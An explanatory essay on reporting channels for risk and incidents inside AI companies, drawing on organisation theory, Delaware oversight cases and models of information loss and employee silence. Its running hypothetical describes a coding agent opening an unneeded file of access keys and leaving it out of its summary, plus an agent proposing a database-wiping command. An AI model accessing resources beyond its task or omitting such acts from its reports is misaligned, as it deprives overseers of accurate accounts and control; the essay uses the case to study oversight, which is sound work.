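# How risk information travels inside AI companies: formal and informal channels for risk assessment and incident reporting

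## What is a communication channel, and what does it govern?

A communication channel is a route by which information can get from one person to another. Inside a company, channels range from scheduled meetings and incident forms to chat messages and conversations in the corridor. Organisation theorists have studied them for decades, mostly to explain how firms coordinate their work. In AI safety, the narrower concern is whether warnings reach people who can act on them. Testers and engineers are often the first to see a danger in an AI model, but the people who can delay a release are usually several levels above them.

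For a while, a company's employees may be the only people who can see a risk. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, use their newest systems internally first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect these companies to keep a growing number of systems internal, possibly permanently.

Risk information is anything, from a test result to one person's unease, that should change a judgement of how likely or severe a harm is. A decision maker is the person or body able to stop, delay or change the activity that creates the risk.

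### One odd test run

Suppose an evaluator, someone who tests models before release, gives a new coding agent the same repair task 200 times. In run 143, the agent opens a file of access keys that the repair did not require. It does nothing with the keys, fixes the program, and does not mention the file in its summary. For this observation to be useful, people have to complete six steps: notice it, interpret it, report it, route the report, decide what to do, and answer the person who reported it.

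Whether she notices depends on whether she reads the transcript. Reading two hundred transcripts takes a long time, and the much shorter score sheet lists run 143 as a pass. An automated monitor might flag the file if someone had listed it, but monitors miss a good deal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those services were already in operation, so the figure does not carry over to pre-release tests, but it is a reason not to rely on software alone to notice problems.

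Then she has to work out what she has seen. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, distinguish uncertainty, which is lacking the answer to a question one can already ask, from equivocality, which is having several conflicting interpretations and not being clear even about what to ask. She can reduce her uncertainty about run 143 by repeating the task 2,000 times and counting how often the agent opens the file. She can't learn from the count whether the agent was merely being thorough or was looking for a way around its restrictions. To work that out, she probably needs to talk to someone who knows how the company trained it. If she decides on her own that it was a glitch, the matter goes no further.

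Suppose she is worried enough to report it. The company's form has a field for the test the model failed, but it failed none. She may also wonder whether one run in 200 is worth anyone's time, or she may be busy with the next model.

She writes to her team lead anyway. The lead sees the word "keys" and sends the note to the security team, which establishes that the keys were dummies made up for the test and closes the ticket. Everyone has acted sensibly, but the question about the model's conduct never reaches the people who study model conduct, which is a failure of routing. A message can also lose content as it passes up through layers of management, even when it is going to the right place.

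At the deciding step, a person who can delay the release has to consider the matter and decide what to do. This step can fail if the note reaches that person the day after the release meeting, if it describes a behaviour but contains no request, or if it is addressed to six people and each assumes another is dealing with it.

The evaluator needs an answer to her note, but companies can easily skip it because it looks like a courtesy. Without one, she cannot tell whether her note was read and dismissed or never opened, so she has no basis for deciding whether to add evidence or to escalate, which means passing a serious matter to someone with more authority. An answer would also have let her correct the routing error, since she could have written back that dummy keys were irrelevant.

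Small losses at each step compound, so a company full of fairly conscientious people can still miss a lot. If each of the five steps up to the decision worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 59 of every 100 such observations would end in a decision. The nine-in-ten rate is invented, and real failures are surely not independent.

### Formal and informal channels

A formal channel is a route the organisation has defined, with a named recipient, an expected form and usually a record. An informal channel rests on personal contact or habit, and nobody using it has a duty to answer. Fish, Kraut and colleagues (1992), in *Evaluating Video as a Technology for Informal Communication*, add that formal communication follows the hierarchy while informal communication cuts across it. *Interaction and Outeraction*, a study of instant messaging at work, describes informal exchanges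 as generally impromptu, brief, rich in context and between two people.

| | Formal channel | Informal channel |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Depends on the calendar or the queue, unless there is an urgent route | Minutes, if the right person is around |
| Richness | Often low (forms, figures), though a review meeting can be high | High in conversation, lower in text |
| Record | Usually dated and retrievable | Often none, or a scattered chat log |
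| Reach | Everyone on the list, including strangers | People the sender knows or can find |
| Duty to answer | The named recipient can have one | None |
| Dependence on personal ties | Low | High |

Daft and Lengel define richness as the ability of information to change someone's understanding within a given time. They rank face-to-face talk highest because it offers tone, gesture, ordinary language and immediate feedback, which lets the speaker notice and correct misunderstandings as they form. The telephone comes next, followed by personal documents such as letters and memos, then impersonal documents, and finally tables of numbers.

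Richness and informality are separate properties, although they often go together. For example, a scheduled review in which eight people argue around a table is formal but rich, while a one-line chat message is informal but poor.

A small trial at Bellcore, an American telecommunications laboratory, gives some idea of how people choose a channel for a message. For four weeks in 1990, Fish and colleagues gave 23 interns and mentors a desktop video system. The participants used it to ask about the status of work, get quick answers and arrange meetings. They walked to each other's offices when they had a problem to solve, and mentors gave performance feedback in person. The technology is now obsolete, and people walked over partly because the system could not show a shared screen or blackboard. Still, run 143 seems like a problem that people would discuss in person.

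Email and chat have since made informal communication less dependent on knowing people personally. In 1987, Feldman argued in *Electronic Mail and Weak Ties in Organizations* that email connects people who would otherwise not share information, because it lets them easily find others with common interests. A company-wide chat room goes further, since an evaluator can post there and reach 500 colleagues, none of whom has to reply.

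According to Daft and Lengel, the mechanisms do not readily substitute for one another, so a company cannot simply pick the better type. Periodic reports cover the parts of the work that the organisation already understands and can measure, so a monthly table of pass rates will never include run 143. Daft and Lengel had not tested their ordering of mechanisms and called it tentative, but this point seems hard to dispute, because a report cannot contain a column for a question nobody has thought of yet. People can raise such a question in conversation, but conversation leaves no record. If the evaluator raises the matter over coffee in January, she has nothing to show in March, and the colleague who listened may have forgotten.

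### Up, across and out

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that senior managers make the major decisions about risk, while people several levels below them create and observe the risk. Information about risk therefore has to travel upward. The paper recommends a clear escalation process for when the level of risk changes quickly.

Information moving across teams gets less attention than information moving up, and may matter as much. The security team knows what the access keys would have opened. The training team knows whether it rewarded the agent for reading everything it could find, and another evaluator may have seen the same thing last month and said nothing. None of these people outranks the others, so a report sent upward connects them only when it reaches a shared boss. Daft and Lengel expect departments to need more conversation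 the more they differ in training, goals and jargon, and more data the more they depend on each other's work. Security and model research differ a great deal and depend on each other heavily, so they need both.

Companies also have to share risk information with people their systems have harmed or could harm, other developers with similar systems, and public authorities. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect comprehensive data on incidents in their own systems, while public databases hold only what someone has reported publicly or volunteered. Stix and colleagues want companies to give selected government agencies information about a system's capabilities, test results and safety measures even before the system goes into internal use. Sidhu and colleagues note that some harms are so diffuse that a developer learns of them only when the affected people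 complain, so companies also need a way to receive information from outside.

### Before a decision and after an event

Risk assessment and incident reporting both use these channels. Risk assessment is the process of judging what harms a model or activity could cause, how likely they are and whether to proceed. It needs information before a decision, so an evaluator's note is much less useful if it arrives a day after the release meeting. Incident reporting begins with an event and isn't tied to a scheduled decision, though delay can let the harm spread.

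In this terminology, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or breached a limit set for it. If the agent from the example took a real key, logged in to a customer's server that its instructions had put off limits, and changed a setting there, that would be an incident even if the change affected nobody. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. Suppose the agent asks permission to run a routine-looking command, as its rules require, and an engineer reads it closely, sees that it would wipe the customer's database, and refuses. The agent stayed within its limits and nobody was harmed, but the event is a near miss because a less careful engineer might have approved the command.

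Run 143 is risk information even though the agent broke no rule and nothing was about to go wrong. A company that collects only incidents and near misses will not collect it.

Other bodies define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts alleged near-harm as an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards, requires harm and has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, as quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). These differences matter in practice because the definition on a reporting form affects what people report. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries have such systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accordingly lists explicit coverage of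 near misses among its criteria for official reporting arrangements.

Risk assessment and incident reporting should inform each other. An assessment describes how harm could come about and identifies measurable warning signs, so staff know what to watch for. Campos and colleagues want a serious surprise in testing to trigger a new round of risk analysis, and they suggest using logs of real-world incidents to catch assessments that were too optimistic. Suppose the assessment of the coding agent contains the sentence "the agent does not seek out credentials". Run 143 bears directly on that claim, but whoever wrote it can take the run into account only if they hear about it. Banking and aviation have built this link into their rules. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the Basel II framework for banks treats near-miss data as an input to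 risk management, and international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

### In what sense a channel governs

A communication channel carries messages, and its list of recipients determines who must be told something and who may remain unaware of it. For example, if reports about model behaviour go to the security team but not to the release committee, the committee can approve the release in good conscience. The channel also affects whom a court can later treat as having known about the reports.

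American company law has worked this out most fully in cases unrelated to AI. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 2019, a shareholder had sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a lethal outbreak of listeria. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) lists the failings: the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure for bringing concerns to it. Managers had seen warning signs of contamination and never passed them on. The court reinstated the claims even though the directors had not known of these signs, because the alleged absence of any board-level reporting system was itself the fault.

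Two years later, a lower Delaware court let a similar suit against Boeing's directors proceed after two fatal crashes. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), the court found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board lacked a reporting system for aircraft safety and had not responded properly to warning signs. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) notes that the court also thought it reasonable to infer that favourable information missing from the company's documents did not exist. Informal discussions of safety may therefore not help directors in court if no one records them.

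Both rulings concerned only whether a suit could go ahead. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats the courts' description of such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

### Knowing and having the authority to act

The evaluator who knows about run 143 cannot stop the release, and the head of the company, who can, does not know about the run. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) describes two remedies: move the knowledge to the person with the right to decide, or move the right to the person with the knowledge. Channels are a means of carrying out the first remedy. The second would mean, for instance, letting an evaluator hold a release for two days on her own judgement. This avoids the routing problem, but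 the company then needs some way to ensure that she uses the power well.

Passing on knowledge takes more effort than it appears to in hindsight. Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act. A detail is easy to pass on once someone knows it is crucial, but beforehand it is one of a great many. To be sure of reporting run 143 upward, the evaluator would have had to report every oddity she saw, and most of them would have been useless to the reader. This seems to me the best reply to criticism made in hindsight, and any fair judgement of a failed channel has to allow for it.

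A person can also have the right to decide without controlling the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right "formal authority" and the effective control "real authority". In their model, a superior informs herself about a choice with probability *E*, and her subordinate does so with probability *e*. When she is informed, she picks what she prefers. When she is not, she approves what the subordinate proposes, because she might do worse by guessing. The subordinate therefore decides in practice with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If an executive is informed about one release in five and a product lead about nine in ten, the product lead has real authority over 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of releases, even though the executive has formal authority over all of them.

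How much this matters depends on how closely the executive's and the product lead's interests align. If the executive's best choice is worth *B* to her, and the product lead's favourite is worth on average a fraction α of that, she can expect *E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B*, minus the effort of informing herself. With α at one half, the figures above give her 0.56*B* before subtracting that effort. A channel that brings her the evaluator's finding directly raises *E*, but one that brings her everything may lower it, since in the model an overloaded superior has less time to learn about each matter and endorses more proposals that she would have rejected.

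The evaluator has neither kind of authority. She cannot make the decision, and the product lead writes the summary that the executive reads. Campos and colleagues propose to address part of this problem with a risk register, a continuously updated list that names an owner responsible for managing each identified risk. If someone had already entered the risk of an agent opening files of keys, the evaluator would at least know whom to write to about it.

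## How does a warning get lost on its way up?

Some warnings are never given, because the person who sees the danger is afraid to speak or expects nothing to come of it. Many others would be lost even if everyone in the company were competent and unafraid. Messages degrade as people retell them, and summaries leave out the doubts behind a conclusion. The evidence for a danger may be split among people who never share what they know. It is also hard to trust the details of a warning from someone with a stake in the decision. Economists and organisation theorists described all of these problems between the 1950s and the 1980s, mostly with factories and government departments in mind.

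### Loss through layers

Messages can become distorted as they pass from person to person. Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US foreign service, called this "whispering down the lane". In a passage that Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson quote on Econlib, he argued that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, added that the errors lean in one direction, so the people at the top of a tall hierarchy may get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

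Downs offered this as a hypothesis, and his paper left out the supporting arguments to fit a word limit. He also meant it to apply to "bureaus", large organisations whose output has no market price. General Motors as a whole is not a bureau under this definition, but he allowed that a department inside a profit-making company could be one. By that reasoning, a safety team at an AI company probably is too.

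Downs attributed much of the distortion to officials' self-interest. Oliver Williamson, in "Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size" (1967), argued that information would be lost even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' goals (quoted at length in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, 2015). Williamson's evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell a passage or redraw a picture, each working from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, it was recognisably a cat. The participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Staff who can forward an original email should do better, but staff who summarise someone else's summary on a slide are doing much the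 same thing as Bartlett's participants.

In Williamson's model, each subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of a superior's intentions, so in a firm with *n* levels, a fraction *a*ⁿ⁻¹ of the intentions at the top is carried out at the bottom. The same multiplication applies to information going up. Suppose five managers stand between the evaluator who noticed run 143 and the person who can delay the release, and each passes a warning on with probability 0.8. The warning arrives with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, even though none of the managers is especially careless.

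With three managers instead of five, the figure would be 51%. But a flatter company gives each manager more people to listen to. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn compare two ways of organising a hundred workers. A firm with ten subordinates per manager has three levels, and a firm with five per manager has four. If each step in the taller firm preserves 90% of a message, 73% survives its three steps. The flatter firm has only two steps, so it does better if each preserves more than about 85%. Whether each step does so depends on how much worse managers listen when they have twice as many subordinates, which can't be worked out from the model.

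Economists have disputed whether the losses must compound. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller (1980) built a model in which a firm with effective monitoring could grow without limit and stay just as efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject it because no copy can be more faithful than its original. That is true of copies, but a manager who finds a summary odd can phone the evaluator and get the original, and multiplying the losses assumes that nobody in the chain does this.

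The 33% figure also applies only if every warning is equally likely to be passed on. Suppose half of the warnings are clear, such as a failed test, and every manager passes them on. The other half are murky, like run 143, and each manager passes them on with probability 0.6. The first manager still forwards 80% of what she receives. All the clear warnings reach the top, but only 8% of the murky ones do. An executive who judged the channel by the warnings she had seen would think it was working very well.

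### A second route

Downs thought that duplicate channels and ways around the middle layers look wasteful but are necessary, because people at the top otherwise can't tell how much distortion the official channel introduces. Even a fairly poor second route can double the chance that a warning arrives. Suppose the evaluator can also write to a safety committee, and that this route delivers a warning with probability 0.5. Both routes fail with probability 0.67 × 0.5, or 34%, so at least one succeeds 66% of the time, up from 33% with the first route alone.

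We can multiply the two failure rates only if the routes fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more or less likely. Suppose the fifth manager on the main route is an executive who also receives everything the committee sends up. She decides only once whether to pass on each warning, and she passes on 80% of them.

- The main route reaches her with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%.
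- The committee route must reach her with probability 0.625 if it is still to deliver half of all warnings on its own.
- At least one copy therefore reaches her 78% of the time, and 80% of those go further, which makes 62%.

The fall from 66% to 62% is small only because she is receptive. If she decided the subject was settled and passed on one warning in ten, the two routes together would deliver about 8%. Adding more routes that end with her would help little, because the total can't exceed the share she accepts. Five separate routes, each with a 0.5 probability of delivering a warning, would together deliver 97%. Companies should probably count the different people their reporting channels end with, rather than the channels themselves.

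Reporting routes can also fail together because they carry the same note. If the evaluator describes run 143 vaguely, both recipients get the same vague account.

### Conclusions without their doubts

A message can get through without the part that mattered. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) call one form of this "uncertainty absorption", in which people draw an inference from a body of evidence and then pass on the inference instead of the evidence. The recipient can no longer check the reasoning and has to decide how far to trust the sender. This gives whoever writes the summary considerable influence, much like the product lead with "real authority" in Aghion and Tirole's model.

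The evaluator of run 143 might write that the agent opened a file of keys once in 200 runs and that she does not know why. Her lead might then report "an isolated anomaly, rate 0.5%". From that, the head of testing could report "no significant credential issues", and the release summary could show a green box. Each of them could defend what they wrote. But with one occurrence in 200 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 7,900 to about one in 36. Over a million similar customer tasks, that means between roughly 130 and 27,500 opened files. The lead's "0.5%" already leaves out this range, and nobody above the lead has a reason to ask about it.

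Doubts that look minor separately can also add up. Suppose three teams each think there is a 20% chance that their part of the system has a serious problem, and each accurately reports "probably fine". If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one part has a serious problem is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. An executive who receives the three reports would need the 20% figures to work this out.

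Warnings can lose detail for ordinary reasons. An Econlib post about experts in organisations cites lack of time and the translation of jargon, which makes a report readable but less precise. The writer once described a blizzard to students in Louisiana as a "hurricane with snow", which conveyed how serious it was but would mislead anyone who took it literally. The post also notes that asking for clarification is harder in a large organisation, because the reader and the expert have to communicate through intermediaries.

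Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) gives a rule from Downs's later work that the longer messages are, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from in a given period. A chief executive who insisted on raw transcripts would hear from almost nobody, so some loss of detail is unavoidable. It seems feasible, though, to keep a few items unchanged in every summary, such as the number of runs, the range of plausible rates, and the name of the person who saw the event.

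### Knowledge in separate places

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied disasters in which there may have been nobody with a warning to send. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he reviewed the public inquiries into three of them and found rigid institutional beliefs, neglected complaints from outsiders, and "decoy phenomena", visible problems that draw attention away from the dangerous one.

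One of his cases was a 1968 collision at Hixon in Staffordshire, where an express train hit a road transporter carrying an electrical transformer over an automatic level crossing. Eleven people died. To see the danger, someone had to know both that the barriers came down less than half a minute before a train arrived, as the railway did, and how slowly the load moved, as the haulage firm did.

Turner developed the idea of disaster incubation in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), and the essay *Disaster Incubation* traces the term to that book. During incubation, events that conflict with the accepted view of the hazards accumulate, and nobody puts them together. When a disaster occurs, usually not everyone is surprised. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Portuguese slides on the book's 1997 edition, stresses that knowledge about risks and precautions is unevenly distributed, and asks who exactly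 is surprised.

A danger can go unreported even when everyone behaves correctly, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has learned to seek out credentials. The evaluator has seen an odd run, the training team has noticed something strange in its reward data, and customer support has received a complaint. Each clue is four times as likely if the model has the problem as if it does not.

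Each clue alone raises the probability from 1% to about 4%. If the company asks staff to escalate anything above 10%, all three groups are right to stay quiet, and even a perfect chain of command would have no warning to pass on. Someone who held all three clues would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 4 × 4 × 4, which gives 64 to 99, or a probability of 39%. This assumes that the clues are independent. If the complaint and the odd run have the same innocent cause, the probability is lower.

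The security team's closed ticket about the dummy keys would be a good example of what Turner calls a decoy. The team had answered a definite question, whether the keys were real, and the closed ticket gave the impression that someone had dealt with the matter.

Turner worked backwards from disasters, which is a serious limitation. Inquiries will find scattered clues after any accident, but presumably many organisations have similar clues and never have an accident. His cases show how a danger can go unrecognised, but not how often scattered clues point to a real danger.

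### Senders with something at stake

Tullock's whispering chain and Turner's scattered clues can keep a warning from the executive even when nobody wants her to be wrong. In practice, the people who report a risk often care what she decides. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a better-informed sender can tell a receiver when the two want somewhat different outcomes. It proves that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. The messages can be more informative when the two parties' interests are closer.

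In the standard example, the risk *m* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A product lead knows *m*, and an executive does not. The executive chooses a judgement *y* and loses (*y* − *m*)², so she wants to be exactly right. The product lead wants her to judge the risk lower than it is by a bias *b*, here 0.1, so he loses (*y* − *m* + 0.1)². He can say anything without penalty, and she can't check it.

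Exact figures are useless here. If she took them at face value, he would report a risk of 0.5 as 0.4. If she learned to add 0.1 back, he would report it as 0.3.

He can, however, credibly tell her whether the risk is below or above some cutoff *c*. When she hears "below", her best judgement is the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. When she hears "above", it is (1 + *c*)/2. The arrangement holds only if a lead whose risk is exactly *c* is indifferent between the two messages. His preferred judgement, *c* − *b*, must therefore lie halfway between her two responses:

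*c* − *b* = *c*/2 + 1/4, so *c* = 1/2 + 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.7, and the two credible messages are "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". She responds with judgements of 0.35 and 0.85 respectively. At a bias of 0.25 the cutoff reaches 1, so "below" covers every case and gives her no information, as it does at any larger bias. Sending *n* different messages is possible only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1, where *b* is the bias. Three messages are therefore possible only if the bias is below about 0.083, and a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven.

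The executive in this model hears "below" 70% of the time and "above" 30% of the time, and her average judgement is 0.5, which is correct. But she can't tell a risk just below the threshold from a very small one. Risks of 0.69 and 0.02 produce the same message, and she judges both at 0.35.

This hurts the lead too. His expected loss is about 0.041, but it would be 0.010 if he could commit to reporting exactly. That is an argument for deciding what a test report will include before anyone has seen the results, while he still has reason to agree.

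The same algebra applies to someone who wants the risk judged higher than it is. With a bias of 0.1 in that direction, the cutoff falls to 0.3, and the credible messages are "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The executive judges the risk to be 0.65 whenever the message is "above 0.3", even if the true risk is 0.95. Colleagues who discount a known worrier's warnings may be reasoning correctly, but the result is dangerous when the worrier has found something very bad. Either sender can be biased without being selfish, like the officials Downs calls "zealots", who are loyal to a narrow policy they believe in.

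The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the executive can't check what the lead tells her. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older line of models in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but cannot lie. Test logs are closer to verifiable information. An executive who knows that a log exists can ask for it, and can draw her own conclusions if the lead refuses. But the executive in the example has never heard of run 143, so she doesn't know to ask for its log.

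### The price of more routes

Opening more routes for warnings makes them less likely to get lost, but it also lets more mistaken warnings through. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging two fallible reviewers of investment projects. In a hierarchy, a project needs the approval of both reviewers, and in a "polyarchy", either can approve it alone. If each reviewer approves with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The same comparison can be applied to warnings by reading "approve a project" as "pass on a warning".

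Suppose each of two reviewers, deciding independently, has an 80% chance of passing on a grave warning and a 20% chance of passing on a mistaken one. Requiring both to approve lets through 64% of the grave warnings and 4% of the mistaken ones. Requiring only one to approve lets through 96% of the grave warnings and 36% of the mistaken ones. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also covers committees, which can set a requirement in between, such as two votes out of three. The table applies these rules to 1,000 reports, of which 10 are grave.

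| Who must pass it on | Grave reports that arrive (of 10) | Mistaken reports that arrive (of 990) | Total arriving | Share that is grave | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone | 8.0 | 198 | 206 | 3.9% | 1,000 |
| Both of two | 6.4 | 40 | 46 | 13.9% | 1,206 |
| Either of two | 9.6 | 356 | 366 | 2.6% | 1,794 |
| Two of three | 9.0 | 103 | 112 | 8.0% | 2,320 |

(The last column assumes that a second reviewer reads a report only when the rule makes it necessary, and that the third member of the committee reads only those on which the other two disagree.)

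Moving from "both" to "either" lets through 3.2 more grave reports and about 317 more mistaken ones, or 99 for every additional grave report. Sah and Stiglitz's general condition gives the same number. "Either" is the better rule if missing a grave warning is more than 99 times as bad as handling a false alarm. When a danger could injure people or expose a hospital's records, wasting half an hour of an executive's time surely does less than a ninety-ninth as much harm as missing the warning, so "either" looks like the easy choice.

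The choice between these systems is harder when her time is limited. Suppose she can examine 100 reports properly and picks them at random from those that arrive. Under "both", she reads all 46 and finds 6.4 grave ones. Under "either", she reads 100 of 366 and finds 2.6, and she would have to read about 244 to find as many as under "both". She finds the most, 8.0, with the committee of three, but it requires nearly twice as many reviews as "both".

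Picking at random is a pessimistic assumption. If both reviewers read everything and each report showed how many of them had passed it on, she could start with the 46 that both had passed on and spend the rest of her time on those that only one had. She would then find 6.9 grave reports, slightly more than under "both". So a company can open more routes without overloading its executives, as long as it sorts what comes in. The risk of sorting is that a report only one reviewer took seriously goes to the back of the queue.

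### Where the models stop

These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that managers make mistakes independently of one another. Sah and Stiglitz also give a formula for several parallel chains of reviewers, 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵐ for *m* chains of *n* people. With the probabilities used above, eight chains of five managers each would deliver 96% of grave warnings and 0.3% of mistaken ones. They prove that a sufficiently elaborate structure can screen perfectly, and that cost is the only obstacle. But forty people who work for the same company, with the same training and the same launch date, are likely to overlook many of the same things.

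The probabilities may also depend on the hierarchy itself. Reitzig and Maciejovsky point out that it may change a manager's readiness to pass information up, and that existing theories disagree about the direction. In the economists' version, a middle manager uses her boss as a second check, so she has less to fear from forwarding something doubtful. It is just as easy to imagine two reviewers who each read less carefully because the other exists. Adding a reviewer could then lower everyone's *p*, which would make the table wrong.

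Sah and Stiglitz also assume that reviewers tell each other only their verdicts, which is an extreme case of uncertainty absorption. Two reviewers who spend ten minutes discussing run 143 can do better than any voting rule, because one may know a fact that explains the other's doubt. The model also treats every report as either grave or mistaken. Run 143 may be neither. Nobody yet knows what it means, and the right response might be another week of testing.

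None of the formulas covers what happens after a warning arrives. Brookings describes how the US department responsible for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had grown from 10 layers of senior executives to 18 by the time a spying scandal broke at the laboratory in the late 1990s. Many people in Washington had heard about the laboratory's weaknesses, even though, by the theory of layers, word of them should not have reached the top. The difficulty was finding anyone who could be held responsible.

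## Why do people who see a risk stay silent?

The evaluator who noticed run 143 wrote to her team lead, but many employees who notice something similar tell no one. Researchers have studied this silence since about 1970, and they repeatedly give two explanations: people expect to suffer for speaking up, or they expect it to change nothing. These have different remedies, so a company needs to know which one applies. People also stay silent when neither applies, because giving bad news is unpleasant in itself.

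### Reluctance to bring bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published an experiment on a tendency they called the "mum effect", keeping quiet about undesirable messages. Participants learned that another participant, Glen, should phone home about either good or bad news. They were less willing to tell him when the news was bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to exclude other explanations for this reluctance, such as an existing relationship with the recipient or an obvious punishment for delivering the message.

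In a summary of the experiment, Vaswani (2014) notes that all but one of the participants conveyed the message after Glen prompted them. This suggests that asking is an easy remedy. An evaluator who would never bring up run 143 herself may well mention it if someone asks what surprised her this week.

Letting people report a risk in writing may not make them more willing to share it. In an experiment with 309 people, *It's More Than Self-Presentation* compared good and bad news delivered face to face, by text message and by email. People were more reluctant to share bad news, and their reluctance did not vary with the channel. They seemed to worry privately about distressing the recipient, whereas earlier work had suggested that messengers worry about how they themselves will look.

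People may also be most reluctant to pass on bad news when it is important, which is when silence does the most damage. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders returned more of the cards with favourable messages, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finding may not apply inside companies, because returning a stranger's postcard is very different from reporting a fault to one's boss.

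### Fear and futility

At work, the person an employee would tell about a risk is often someone who decides on promotions. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. One man at a non-profit organisation said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

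The interviewers sorted the reasons people gave into eight categories. Most people gave more than one.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Getting a name as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| A structure or culture closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Damage to a working relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would make no difference | 25% |
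| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

Fear of retaliation ranks near the bottom of the reasons people give for staying silent. A company can forbid managers to dismiss or demote people for raising concerns, but it can't stop colleagues from thinking of someone as a complainer. Milliken and her co-authors argue that people with this label lose credibility and get left out of discussions, then struggle to get cooperation, and finally do their jobs less well. They therefore lose the informal channels they would need for their next warning.

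The sample limits how far these percentages generalize. The interviewees came from four part-time MBA classes and volunteered for a study they knew was about speaking up, so people with a story to tell were probably more likely to take part. The interviews also focused on times when people stayed silent, and without a comparison to times when the same people spoke up, the study can't show which worries caused the silence.

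Silence can spread through a whole workforce. Of the 34, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Morrison and Milliken (2000) had already named this collective withholding in *Organizational silence*, which presents a theoretical model without data. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* summarises the two beliefs behind it, that speaking up has bad consequences and that it makes no difference. Employees learn these beliefs from one another, so someone can be afraid of a manager who has never punished anybody. The same article cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

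A small calculation shows why the two beliefs need separate treatment. Suppose an employee assigns a value of 100 to preventing a harm, −50 to suffering retaliation, and −2 to the time and trouble of writing a report. She thinks a report has a 30% chance of preventing the harm and an 80% chance of bringing retaliation. Speaking is worth 30 − 40 − 2 = −12 to her, so she stays silent. If the company halves the risk of retaliation, speaking is worth 30 − 20 − 2 = +8, so she speaks.

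At a second company nobody ever retaliates, but she thinks a report has only a 1% chance of changing anything, so speaking up is worth 1 − 2 = −1. Stronger protection against retaliation can't help, because she already has nothing to fear. Raising the chance that her report changes something to 5% would be enough to make speaking up worthwhile.

People who stay silent out of fear need protection from retaliation, anonymity, or a recipient outside the chain of command. Those who think reporting is futile need answers, visible changes, and a recipient with the power to act. Anonymous reporting can make reporting seem more futile if nobody can write back to the sender. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) gives some empirical support for the distinction between fear and futility. In the study, speaking up was tied more closely to whether people thought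 they would have an impact, and holding back more closely to whether they felt safe.

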